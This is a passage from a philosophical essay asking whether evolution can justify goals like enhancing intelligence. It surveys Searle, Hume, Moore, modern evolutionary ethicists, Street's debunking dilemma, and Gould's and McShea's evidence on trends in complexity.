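1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

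Searle added premises to connect the steps, but claimed that none of them was moral. Some are empirical, for example that Jones speaks English and is not hypnotised or acting in a play. He took others to be true by definition, for example that to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. The last two steps also require other things to be equal, because another duty might override the promise.

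Judith and James Thomson replied that this condition contains a hidden moral premise. To know that other things are equal, we need to know that Jones has no weightier duty, such as using the money to save a destitute relative. Searle had anticipated this objection and suggested moving the condition into the conclusion, which would then be that Jones ought to pay if other things are equal. Pigden agrees that this would still be a moral conclusion, so the Thomsons' reply is not enough to refute Searle's argument.

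R. M. Hare made what is now the standard objection, and Pigden defends a version of it. When Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, it follows only that Anand ought to get out of check *by the rules of chess*. If the building is on fire, he ought to leave instead. In the same way, Searle's facts establish only that, by the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay. To conclude that he morally ought to pay, we must add that people morally ought to follow those rules. Most of us already believe this, so we barely notice that Searle's argument needs it.

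Searle answered that whether we should have the institution of promising is a separate question, asked from outside the institution. Inside it, he wrote, asking whether one ought to keep promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. But the same could be said of institutions that we reject. Under the old code of duelling, a gentleman who received a proper challenge ought to have fought, and anyone who doubted this had not understood the code. It does not follow that he morally ought to have fought. Hare was therefore right to reply that the rules of a practice bind us morally only if we have some moral reason to go along with it.

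Even if Searle were right, his argument would not help anyone who wants to derive goals from evolution. Jones is obligated because he made a promise within a practice that he and Smith both understood, and we have made no such promise to follow natural selection. If we described evolution as a game that the most intelligent species wins, "we ought to become more intelligent" would hold only under the rules of that game, and we would still need a reason to play it.

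### An "ought" that depends on a desire

Some uses of "ought" do follow from facts, because they only connect a means with an end. Hume thought that reason could influence conduct in two ways, by helping us discover that something we would want exists or work out how to get it. In his example, a man who sees a fruit in the distance may be wrong about whether it tastes good or how to reach it, and both are mistakes of fact. If he wants the fruit and can only reach it with a ladder, we can say that he ought to fetch a ladder, meaning only that he needs one to get what he wants.

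Evolutionary biology supports many statements of the form "if you want X, you ought to do Y". If you want bacteria to remain vulnerable to an antibiotic, you ought to use it sparingly, because heavy use favours resistant strains. This does not cross the is-ought gap, because it does not imply that you should want the drug to keep working. In the same sense, a burglar who wants to get in unseen ought to try the back door, but it does not follow that he ought to burgle the house. So "if you want cleverer descendants, you ought to edit these genes" could be sound biology, and even someone who does not want cleverer descendants could accept it.

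### Moore's open question

If logic alone cannot get us from evolution to "ought", defining "good" in evolutionary terms might. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that nobody can define "good" by listing the parts of what it stands for. We can define a horse that way, because a horse has a heart, a liver and four legs in a certain arrangement. Moore thought that goodness, like yellow, was simple and had no parts to list. Physicists can say which vibrations of light make us see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word. Similarly, he thought that philosophers who found some other property in all good things had often mistaken it for goodness itself, a mistake he named the naturalistic fallacy.

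His main argument for this is now known as the open-question argument. Suppose "good" means "pleasant". Then asking whether something pleasant is good would be the same as asking whether something pleasant is pleasant, and nobody who understood the words could wonder about the answer. But people who understand the words do wonder whether a particular pleasure is good, so "good" does not mean "pleasant". Moore thought that any other definition would fail in the same way. He tried a more complicated one, that the good is what we desire to desire, and found that he could still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something.

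The terms that matter in evolutionary ethics do no better:

- **More evolved.** If this means "more changed from its ancestors", a tapeworm qualifies, having lost the gut that its ancestors had. We can sensibly ask whether the change was for the better.
- **Fitter.** Resistant bacteria are fitter than their rivals in a hospital full of antibiotics. A doctor who doubts that this is good has not misunderstood the word "fitter".
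- **More complex.** A tax code can become more complex every year, and taxpayers who ask whether that is good know perfectly well what they are asking.

If a defender insists that "good" simply means "more evolved", the claim that more evolved creatures are good means only that more evolved creatures are more evolved, which gives nobody a reason to produce them. Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of this argument in passing against Jeremy Bentham and Spencer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005).

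Moore did not deny that intelligence is good. He distinguished the meaning of the word "good" from the things that are good, and he gave "Intelligence is good and intelligence alone is good" as an example of the form that a true statement about those things might take. His objection applies only to someone who claims that such a statement is true by definition and so needs no defence.

### Moore on Spencer

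In the next chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore turned to Spencer, who judged conduct both by how evolved it was and by the pleasure it produced. Moore complained that Spencer constantly used "more evolved" as if it meant "higher", which is no part of Darwin's theory. Like T. H. Huxley, he pointed out that the fittest are merely "the fittest to survive", not the best. He noted that people took the displacement of North American Indians as a case of higher races outliving lower ones, and observed, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

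As evidence, Moore cited a passage in which Spencer concludes that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Spencer presents this as an implication of evolution, but he had so far argued only that such conduct is more evolved. Moore charged that Spencer did not notice how much he still had to prove. He did not claim that Spencer consistently defined "better" as "more evolved". He called Spencer's language extremely loose, said that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would be a clearer example, and acknowledged that Spencer's main view was about pleasure.

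He also found a gap in the argument from pleasure. Spencer thought that more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and life is pleasant on balance. Suppose a hundred people each have a surplus of fifty units of pleasure over pain, while a thousand others each have a surplus of one. The larger group has more life, and every life in it is pleasant on balance, but its total surplus is one thousand units, compared with five thousand for the smaller group. If pleasure is the only good, the smaller group is better. Spencer's two conditions are therefore not enough, unless he also valued the quantity of life for its own sake. This objection is more damaging than the one about loose language because it would stand even if Spencer had defined his terms carefully.

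Moore listed some ways of connecting evolution with ethics that involve no fallacy. One could hold that evolution has been an improvement, or that what is more evolved is usually also better. But we would have to know what is better before we could check either claim, and then we would hardly need evolution as a guide. Evolution might also help us find out what is possible and how to achieve it, a use Moore accepted and called "humble" and "ancillary".

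### Frankena, water and Moral Twin Earth

William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore had begged the question. Identifying two properties is a mistake only if they are distinct, and a naturalist who says that goodness is pleasantness denies that they are. Calling the view a fallacy from the outset therefore assumes that it is false. This objection is fair against the name "naturalistic fallacy" but less effective against the open-question argument, which gives a reason to think the meanings differ, namely that competent speakers find the question open. But a naturalist can reply that a correct definition need not be obvious, so people may doubt it even if the meanings are the same.

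Prior concluded in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* that Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists but had not disproved naturalism. These naturalists want "pleasure is good" to be true by definition and also to be an important discovery about how to live. A naturalist who gives up the second claim is consistent but offers much less guidance.

Later critics accept Moore's point about meaning but argue that two words can differ in meaning and still pick out the same property. People used the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew any chemistry, and they could have wondered whether water was H2O without being confused. "Water" therefore does not mean "H2O", even though water is H2O. An open question shows at most a difference in meaning, so goodness may still be a natural property that we have to discover by investigation. Partly for this reason, few philosophers now think that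 Moore refuted every kind of naturalism, though many think that his argument works against naturalists who rely on definitions, as *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* reports.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a different liquid, which the inhabitants call "water". Most people who consider the case say the inhabitants' word means something different from ours. If we said that water is H2O and they said it is not, we would not really be disagreeing.

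Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet where people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to praise and to decide what to do, but a different natural property governs their use of the words. Suppose our use of "right" tracks what has the best consequences, while theirs tracks obedience to certain strict duties. If moral words worked like "water", a traveller from Earth who calls a lie right and a local who calls it wrong would just be talking about different things. But they seem to disagree about whether to tell the lie. Horgan and Timmons concluded that "right" does not pick out a natural property the way "water" does.

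Some naturalists answer that we should put little trust in our reactions to such remote cases. Others say the traveller and the local could disagree about what to do even if their words had different meanings. The thought experiment is therefore not decisive, and a careful naturalist may be able to answer both it and Moore.

That would still not show that goodness is being more evolved. Chemists showed that water is H2O by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen, and by making it again by burning hydrogen. Someone who identifies goodness with being more evolved needs comparable support, and at least the identification should fit the moral judgements we are most confident about. But the malaria parasite has evolved elaborate ways of evading the human immune system, and hardly anyone thinks this has made the world better.

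### What this means for the argument from intelligence

Hume's point shows that the argument from intelligence is invalid without its bridge premise, that we ought to continue what evolution has tended to do. Adding the premise makes the argument valid, so Hume's point no longer applies. A critic who still wants to reject the conclusion has to show that one of the premises is false.

Moore's argument rules out defending the bridge premise by saying that "good" or "ought" already refers to the direction of evolution, but it does not show that the premise is false. Moore likewise said that Bentham's principle of the greatest happiness "may be true all the same" even if Bentham gave a bad reason for it. A defender of the evolutionary premise can still argue for it, but needs to give a better reason.

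Both objections leave facts relevant to what we ought to do. Someone who thinks we ought to reduce suffering might support enhancing intelligence because she expects more intelligent minds to suffer less. If researchers found that greater intelligence brings a greater capacity for suffering, she would have good reason to oppose enhancing it, without having changed her values.

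## Do modern evolutionary theories of ethics escape the objection?

Since the 1980s, several philosophers who know Hume's and Moore's objections well have still tried to connect ethics with evolution or human nature. Most of them start from the traits that natural selection has given human beings, and none claims that evolution leads towards higher forms of life. The best known of them concludes that nothing could justify morality.

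### Richards and the common good

The historian of science Robert Richards defended evolutionary ethics in 1986 and answered five critics later that year in *Justification Through Biological Faith*. He asks readers to grant that natural selection, acting on families and groups, has made people care about their community's welfare, help others at some disadvantage to themselves, and approve of others who do the same. He argues that moral conclusions follow if this is true, but he does not try to prove that it is.

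Richards's first argument compares morality with logic. People reason by rules such as modus ponens, which leads from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". Richards thinks we have also evolved to follow a practical rule that leads from "this would benefit the community" to "I ought to do it". By this rule, someone who sees a child drowning can validly conclude that she ought to try to save the child. This turns the bridge premise into a rule of reasoning, but the rule still needs a defence, just as the premise did.

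The philosopher William Hughes objected that rational people accept the basic principles of logic, whereas people dispute basic moral principles. Richards replied with an experiment in which 11% of scientists with no formal training in logic failed to recognise modus ponens as valid. Almost 60% failed to recognise modus tollens, the inference from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". This answers Hughes but damages Richards's own case, because modus tollens is valid however many scientists miss it. Its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. If the validity of a logical rule does not depend on how many people follow it, then an evolved habit of following the altruistic rule does not justify that rule either.

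His second argument uses a more general rule: if something is fundamentally of a certain kind, it ought to act accordingly. By this rule, we ought to act morally because evolution has made us moral creatures. But this "ought" resembles the one in "there was lightning, so there ought to be thunder", which expresses an expectation rather than an obligation.

Alan Gewirth, another critic, repeated T. H. Huxley's point that evolution also accounts for murderous impulses. Richards answered that those impulses have different evolutionary causes, and that a species can be moral by nature although its members often do wrong, just as Aristotle could call man a rational animal while finding fault with people's arguments. This answer removes the contradiction, but it does not explain why altruism is more fundamental to us than aggression. Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*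 (2009), describes a similar problem with experiments on fairness in monkeys and dogs. Researchers looked for a sense of fairness because people already value it, so finding one can't show that fairness is good. Richards likewise seems to pick out altruism as the moral part of our nature because he already admires it.

### What a human being is for

Other philosophers start from function. A good heart pumps blood well, and this is a fact, not a matter of taste. In *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003), William Casebeer argues that moral claims are facts of a similar kind, about what human capacities are for. On his account, a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection has maintained it in the recent past. In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair counts him among the "optimists", who think that an evolutionary account of morality can vindicate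 it.

Teehan and diCarlo (2004), in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*, reject any argument that we ought to do something simply because it is a natural function. They discuss a 1984 article by the philosopher Michael Levin, who claimed that homosexual acts misuse parts of the body and that such misuse tends to make people unhappy, because nature makes creatures enjoy what is good for them. But some people find other kinds of sex, or none, more rewarding. If happiness is the standard, they have a reason not to use their bodies as evolution favoured. Levin himself allowed that celibate priests, who do not fulfil the natural function either, need not be unhappy.

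Teehan and diCarlo nevertheless praise Casebeer's book, which draws on Aristotle and the American philosopher John Dewey as well as on biology. Casebeer can reply that he cares about how a whole person functions among other people, and that one organ's function may matter little to that. He would then need a way to rank functions, which natural selection does not provide. If jealousy has persisted because it keeps sexual rivals away, a man whose jealousy frightens off every visitor would have a trait that performs its function well but makes his household miserable.

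Philippa Foot avoids this difficulty in *Natural Goodness* (2001) by separating function from the history of natural selection. She starts from how members of a species live. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves live by hunting in packs, so a wolf that eats its share but never joins the hunt is defective. Human beings depend on trusting one another's promises, and in Foot's view someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect of the will.

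John McDowell had already raised a problem for this kind of view by imagining a wolf that acquires the power of reason. The wolf could ask why it should join the hunt if it can eat without doing so. The fact that wolves hunt in packs would not answer its question. Foot has a serious reply, which is that people, unlike wolves, live by reasoning about what to do, so a good human being is partly someone who recognises good reasons. But biologists can't find out which reasons are good by observing how most people live. Foot's theory may be right, but it does not allow us to settle ethical questions by appealing to evolution.

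Teehan and diCarlo, following Dewey, give evolution a smaller role. They think values arise when creatures with needs and interests meet a world that may satisfy or frustrate them. On their view, to call an action good in a moral dilemma is to judge that it would resolve the dilemma, and to ask whether it is *really* good is to ask whether it would cause trouble later or frustrate other significant interests. Research on how our emotions evolved can help answer that question. But a town might end a quarrel with a minority by expelling it, and we can call this a bad solution only if we count the minority's interests. We don't learn from evolutionary biology that those interests count. This leaves biology a role close to the "humble" one that Moore allowed.

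### Curry and the sweetness of sugar

In *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, Curry (2006) lists eight mistakes that go by that name and argues that his own theory makes none of them. He builds on Hume's idea that the mind projects values onto the world, much as it projects colours. In Curry's version, values come from evolved desires, and moral values come from the desires that promote the common good, including those behind caring for relatives, sharing work, returning favours and settling disputes peacefully.

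Curry's account respects the is-ought gap, because every "ought" in it begins with something people want, such as to see cheats punished. It also does not imply that whatever is natural is good, because it counts a desire as moral only if the desire promotes the common good.

Christine Korsgaard objects that theories of this kind explain why human beings have moral beliefs, when we want to know what we really ought to do. Curry answers with an analogy. People evolved a taste for sugar because it is a good source of energy. Once we know this, he says, it makes no sense to ask whether sugar is really sweet, because nothing is sweet apart from how it tastes to us. He also thinks justification has to stop somewhere. Hume gave the example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because illness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain.

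The analogy leaves out the practical question of whether to act on a moral desire, or whether to keep it. A man with diabetes may have no doubt that sugar is sweet and still ask whether to eat it, or whether to take a drug that dulls his taste for it. Curry can reply that we answer such questions by consulting our other desires, and that we have nothing else to consult. This is consistent, but his "ought" then gives no reason to someone who lacks the relevant desires, however much the rest of us may blame that person.

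### Ruse on morality without a foundation

Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, accepts the is-ought gap and draws the more radical conclusion, in an essay for The New Atlantis, that nothing justifies what morality requires. He still agrees with most people about what it requires, such as helping others and not cheating. In his view, natural selection gave us our belief in these requirements because the belief helps us cooperate. Natural selection also made morality seem objective, because people who saw it as a mere preference would soon start to ignore it.

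One objection is that evolution also explains why we believe in a train that is speeding towards us, and the train is real. Ruse replies that anyone who failed to detect trains, by sight or by something like a bat's sonar, would die, whereas evolution could have secured cooperation without our morality. He imagines people who believe they have a duty to hate their neighbours, but negotiate with them because they know the hatred is mutual. He names this system after John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state who hated the Soviet communists but dealt with them. In *Building blocks of morality* (2020) he also quotes Darwin's suggestion that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

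These examples support the claim that natural selection did not need to make our moral beliefs true, but they do not show that there is no moral truth. Ruse thinks it would be absurd if people could live full and satisfying lives while doing the opposite of what objective morality demanded. But many slave-owners were probably satisfied with their lives, and this hardly shows that slavery was not wrong.

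Ruse also says that Darwinians admire energy and determination more than meekness. By his own account, this can only describe what some people admire, so it can't give the rest of us a reason to admire those traits.

### Should we remove favouritism towards our own group?

Suppose scientists develop a safe treatment that stops people from treating outsiders worse than members of their own group. The bias probably has an evolutionary explanation. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, suggests that people with this bias directed their help towards relatives or those most likely to return it. The philosophers discussed so far could all accept this explanation, but they would say different things about the treatment.

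Richards could recommend it if it would benefit the community. He thinks that we have learned through culture and reason that skin colour, religion and nationality are superficial. But in his theory culture also determines who belongs to the community, and he thinks that an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin each year for his people's sake could be a good man. A nationalist could use the same theory to recommend a treatment that strengthened the bias. Worse, if some other treatment made us fundamentally selfish, Richards's general rule would imply that we ought to act selfishly.

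Casebeer's answer would depend largely on whether the bias has a function now and how it fits with the rest of a person's life. Foot could point out that people need particular friends and families but do not seem to need contempt for strangers. But she judges human beings by how human beings live, which the treatment might change. We could describe the treated people as defective humans or as healthy members of a new form of life, but neither description settles whether we should create them.

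Curry would ask whether the bias promotes the common good. But some of the desires he counts as moral, such as the desire to care for one's family or build alliances, are partial. Before the treatment, people might feel torn between loyalty to their group and concern for everyone, whereas afterwards they would feel only concern for everyone. They might approve of their own desires in both cases, and Curry has no standard outside our desires for choosing between the two sets.

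Ruse would expect people to resist a treatment that made them care no more about their own children than about strangers, because he thinks we feel stronger obligations to our families. Yet he sees nothing sacred in the way we evolved, so he can't object to the treatment just because it changes our evolved feelings. He also relies on human nature to keep us moral after we learn that morality has no foundation. That reassurance is weaker once people can change human nature.

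None of these philosophers has to keep the bias just because it evolved. They would instead appeal to a view about who counts, how people should live, or what we care about most.

### Can a belief's origins discredit it?

A supporter of the treatment might argue that we favour our own group only because doing so helped our ancestors to reproduce, so we have no reason to think that outsiders matter less. This is an evolutionary debunking argument. Its premises are that a belief had a certain cause and that this kind of cause does not reliably lead to the truth. Its conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false. If you learn that you read the time from a stopped clock, you should no longer trust your belief about the time, although it might be right.

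Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, identifies two difficulties with using such arguments in practical ethics. One is that they presuppose objective truths about value, since a belief about outsiders can fail to track the truth only if there is a truth to track. Curry thinks that values come from our desires, so he can't use a debunking argument against the bias, though he can still say that the bias conflicts with other things we want.

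The other difficulty is keeping the argument from discrediting too much. Our sympathy for strangers also has an evolutionary history, so a similar argument might discredit it. Kahane thinks that debunking a few selected moral beliefs is incompatible with Sharon Street and Richard Joyce's more sweeping argument. The supporter of the treatment has to explain why her own moral beliefs would survive when her opponents' do not. She might do better to argue directly that a stranger's pain hurts as much as a neighbour's.

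### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues against realists, who hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, even those we would have after careful reflection. She begins with evidence that natural selection has influenced our values. Across cultures, people tend to think they should protect their children and repay those who help them. Hardly anyone thinks that being helped is a reason to harm the helper. Chimpanzees show similar tendencies. She thinks selection acted mainly on unreflective impulses that are older than language, and that these impulses then shaped our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was called for, and women might not hold it against them. She admits the details are speculative.

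Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, Street replies that we are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. They might land there, but only by luck. Most of our judgements about value would then probably be wrong.

A realist may answer that careful thought can correct evolution's influence on our values. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But we can only test one value judgement against others, so if natural selection has distorted them all, any correction would rely on distorted judgements.

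Realists may instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly valuable. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She contrasts it with the adaptive link account, on which value judgements helped our ancestors simply by making them act in useful ways. Parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.

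She thinks the adaptive link account is better for three reasons. First, it does not need to assume any independent truths about value. Second, it makes clear how a judgement helped people reproduce, whereas it is unclear how detecting independent moral truths would have helped, since they pose no physical danger. Third, it explains more, including why people are biased against outsiders, which many of us now think mistaken, and why people don't make other possible judgements, such as that we should scream at things because they are purple.

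Street concludes that we should give up realism. In her view, breaking a bone is bad because we were disposed to think so and the judgement survives scrutiny in light of our other values. Strictly, her argument also leaves open that there might be independent truths about value that we know almost nothing about, though few people could live as if they believed that.

### How realists reply

Pain is a promising case for realists, since its badness seems not to depend on our opinions. Street replies that pain involves both a sensation and an immediate dislike of it. She mentions patients who say, after certain drugs or operations, that they still have the sensation but it no longer bothers them. If pain is bad because we dislike it, its badness depends on our attitudes. A realist can accept this and still say the badness does not depend on our *beliefs*. Agony would still be bad for someone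 whose religion taught that it was good for him. This seems a reasonable kind of realism, but it covers only some of what people value.

Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. David Enoch instead explains how our beliefs could match the truth without tracking it. If survival is usually good, and selection favours beliefs that help us survive, then many of those beliefs will point us towards something good. Street's supporters object that Enoch assumes a truth about value in order to show that we can know such truths. He can reply that we also have to rely on our eyes when we check whether our eyesight is reliable. His explanation shows that realism and evolution are compatible, but it gives a person who doubts that survival is good no reason to change their mind.

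The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that truths about reasons need no counterpart in the physical world and that we can discover them by thinking carefully about reasons. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that this view avoids Street's original dilemma, because it does not require evolution to have tracked anything, but argues that Scanlon faces a different version of the dilemma.

### Why this is a problem for evolutionary goals

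This dispute is also a problem for someone who takes her goals from evolution if she believes that we ought to promote intelligence whether or not anyone cares about it. That belief makes her a realist too. Humans have long depended on intelligence to survive, so it would not be surprising if natural selection had disposed us to admire it. If selection has no connection with the truth about value, our admiration is no evidence that intelligence is good.

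She could reply that our ancestors reproduced more successfully because they recognised the value of intelligence. But being intelligent, or choosing intelligent mates and allies, could have helped them whether or not intelligence had any value in itself. And if she trusts evolution to have given us true beliefs about value, she needs a reason to distrust the beliefs it gave us about outsiders.

A bolder reply is that "good" and "favoured by natural selection" pick out the same property, as "water" and "H2O" do. It would then be no coincidence that our values are close to what selection favours. Street replies to such naturalists that we have to rely on our judgements about what is good to find out which natural property goodness is, and that selection has influenced those judgements too.

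She could instead agree with Street that value depends on what we would care about after reflection. The evolutionary trend would then be a reason to promote intelligence only for people who cared about continuing the trend, and anyone who still did not care after reflection would not be making a mistake.

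## Does evolution have a direction?

Anyone who wants to continue an evolutionary trend towards intelligence must assume that the trend exists. Julian Huxley drew progress as a rising curve, and Ray Kurzweil divided it into epochs. The history of life seems to support them. For most of that time no organism was more intelligent than a microbe, and now there are octopuses, crows and people. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted this history but denied that evolution tends towards greater complexity.

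### Gould's wall

Life had to begin with something very simple, because chemistry could not have produced a complex organism directly from the primeval soup. Gould pictured all organisms on a scale with the simplest at the left, and called the lower limit of complexity the "left wall". The first organisms were next to it. Their descendants could hardly become simpler, but some could become more complex, so the range of complexity widened to the right. Most life stayed simple. Bacteria and similar cells were the only life on Earth for more than half the history of life, and Gould argued that they are still its most common form.

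He also objected to the familiar sequence from bacterium to trilobite, fish, dinosaur and human being. It consists of the most complex creature of each period, and hardly any of them descends from the one before. More than 80% of animal species are arthropods, such as insects and crustaceans, but the sequence includes none after the trilobite.

Gould explained the widening range with the analogy of a drunkard who staggers at random between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The drunkard always ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks him in the other direction.

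To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that a lineage starts at the wall and, in each period, becomes one unit more or less complex with equal probability, except that a step from the wall itself must increase complexity. Without the wall, the increases and decreases would cancel out on average, and the lineage's possible positions after *n* steps would form a bell curve centred on the starting point, with a standard deviation of √n. The wall in effect folds the lower half of this curve onto the upper half, so the lineage's average distance from the wall equals the average distance from the centre of the bell curve, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. This gives an average of about √(2n/π), or roughly 8 units after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. A plot of this average alone would show complexity rising, even though, away from the wall, each step is equally likely to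 increase or reduce it.

If there were a real bias, with 55% of the steps going outwards, an average lineage would be about 1,000 units from the wall after 10,000 steps, and almost none would remain near it. Without a bias, lineages are most common near the wall and become rarer further away. Gould saw this pattern in life, which has many bacteria and few large-brained animals.

Gould tested the idea on planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures that build tiny skeletons. They have diversified three times, and each time both the largest species and the average species grew. But when he plotted 377 species, he found that small ones stayed common throughout and that the most frequent size hardly changed. The wall in this case came partly from the researchers' equipment, because they collect the skeletons with sieves, and anything smaller than about 150 micrometres usually washes away.

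### Passive and driven trends

The biologist Daniel McShea distinguishes two ways a trend can arise. In a *driven* trend, lineages change more often in one direction than in the other. In a *passive* trend, they have no such bias, but a boundary such as Gould's wall limits how far they can spread in one direction.

McShea proposed three tests for telling driven trends from passive ones. The first follows the simplest members of a group as it diversifies. If even they become more complex, the trend is probably driven. If they don't, the trend could be either kind, because a weak bias may leave some lineages simple. A more decisive test compares ancestors with their descendants in lineages that begin far from the lower limit on complexity. Increases should outnumber decreases if the trend is driven, and roughly equal them if it is passive. Where the ancestors are unknown, researchers can look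 at how complexity is distributed within a smaller group that began far from the limit. A bias should stretch the distribution towards the complex end, whereas unbiased change should leave it symmetrical.

These tests only work if we distinguish between trends in the maximum, the average and the minimum. Gould cites a study by David Jablonski of 58 genera of fossil clams. In 33 of them, the largest late clam was bigger than the largest early one, but in 22 of those 33, the smallest clams had shrunk or stayed the same size. Most of the genera that seemed to be growing had therefore become more varied in size rather than uniformly bigger.

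Maximum intelligence has risen, since the cleverest animal alive today is far cleverer than any that lived 500 million years ago. The minimum has not, because there are still organisms without a nervous system. Whether the average has risen depends on how we count. If every organism counts equally, the average has barely moved, because bacteria vastly outnumber everything else.

The transhumanist argument that we should continue what evolution has *tended* to do requires a driven trend in intelligence across many lineages, not just our own. A rising maximum is not enough, because it can result from a passive trend, in which lineages that are free to change in either direction lose intelligence as often as they gain it. Someone who continued that process would make some minds simpler and others more complex, with no preference between them. A defender could reply that she only wants to keep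 raising the maximum, but she would then need a reason for caring about the maximum in particular.

Many biologists have had the impression of a general trend in evolution. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, gives a long list of them, from Lamarck and Darwin to several writing in the 1980s and 1990s. *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, accuses Gould of deliberately misrepresenting his colleagues as naive about progress, but the view he attacked was one that many biologists had held. He was not the first to attack it, since McShea also lists sceptics, starting with George Williams in 1966.

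### Backbones, limbs and body size

Researchers can't test the intelligence of extinct animals such as trilobites, so most studies measure the complexity of skeletons instead. McShea counts an organism as more complex if it has more kinds of parts, or more kinds of interaction between them, whatever they do. By this standard, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. Ignoring function lets researchers measure complexity without first deciding which animals are advanced. McShea also distinguishes the number of different parts at one level, such as types of cell, from the number of levels, such as cells within organs within bodies. An animal may gain one sort of complexity and lose another, so the question of whether a human is more complex overall than a trilobite may have no answer.

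McShea's best-known study measured the complexity of backbones by how much their vertebrae differ from one another. A fish's vertebrae are nearly all alike, while a mammal's differ between the neck, the back and the hips. Backbones have become more complex since the first fish, but the vertebrae of those fish differed so little that complexity could only increase. To look for a drive towards complexity, McShea compared living mammals with their ancestors in five groups: squirrels, camels, whales, pangolins, and ruminants such as deer. He used six measurements of each vertebra and three ways of calculating how much the vertebrae differed, and most of the resulting 90 comparisons showed no significant change. Gould reports 24 significant changes but divides them into 13 decreases and 9 increases, which makes 22. With either total, there was no sign of a bias towards complexity.

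However, the sample was small, with about 30 modern mammals, according to the University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*. In 2019, Katrina Jones, Kenneth Angielczyk and Stephanie Pierce tested seven hypotheses about how the mammal backbone became complex. Jones explains in *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity* that they could easily reject a gradual and steady increase, and found that complexity had risen in distinct steps. Pierce Lab's *Evolution of complexity* links the largest steps to a greater capacity for aerobic activity, first in the cynodonts, the group from which mammals evolved, and later in a branch of mammals that includes dogs, whales and primates. Vertebral counts from 1,136 living species also suggest that increases have outnumbered decreases, although passive spreading seems to explain more of the overall pattern.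 The backbone, one of Gould's main examples of a passive trend, now looks partly driven.

Crustaceans provide better evidence of a drive. Some have many similar pairs of limbs, while others have separate kinds for walking, swimming, feeding and carrying eggs. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills, in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (2008), found that limbs became more differentiated over time across 66 major groups in the fossil record. They then paired extinct groups from the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, with living relatives. The living group had more differentiated limbs in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the index. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of 10 or more increases would be about 2%. Because the same change happened in separate lineages, the survival of complex groups over simple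 ones can't fully explain the trend, which the researchers call "probably driven".

Crustaceans have also tended to lose or fuse segments and spines, so their parts have become fewer but more varied. They don't represent life in general, either. Adamowicz points out in Science 2.0's *Increased complexity is this the first rule of evolution* that the finding applies to animals made of repeated units, and that bacteria remain among the most successful living things.

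It is also unclear how steadily differentiation rose in arthropods. *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* (2025) describes a relative of the arthropods from about half a billion years ago that already had a specialised region of gill-bearing segments at its rear. McShea notes that in free-living aquatic arthropods, limb differentiation rose for roughly half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. If so, even a driven trend can stop, and anyone who extends one into the future needs evidence that it is still going.

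The largest of these studies, *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (Heim and colleagues, 2015), concerns body size. Cope's rule is the generalisation that lineages tend to grow bigger. Corals and dinosaurs seem to follow it but birds and insects do not, according to Stanford News (2015). The study covered 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years, nearly three quarters of all the marine genera in the fossil record by Stanford Bio-X's account. Average body volume had increased 150-fold, which would make an animal of the same shape about five times as long. The maximum had grown more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum had shrunk less than tenfold.

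Random drift away from a small starting size could not explain these figures. Yet the smallest animals became even smaller, so the minimum size alone would not have revealed the bias. Heim and colleagues attribute most of the increase to larger-bodied classes diversifying more than others, rather than to widespread selection for bigger bodies within populations. A trend can therefore be driven at one scale and not at another. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates this with simulated groups, in which the whole collection moves in one direction while the lineages inside each group only spread out.

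In 1996, McShea reviewed the evidence and recommended an "emphatic agnosticism" about whether animals in general had become more complex. Later studies make a drive more plausible in some groups, but they concern limbs, backbones and body size. Brains are closer to what transhumanists care about, but they have not grown steadily relative to bodies. After the extinction that killed most dinosaurs, mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell for millions of years before rising again in several groups.

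### Arms races and convergence

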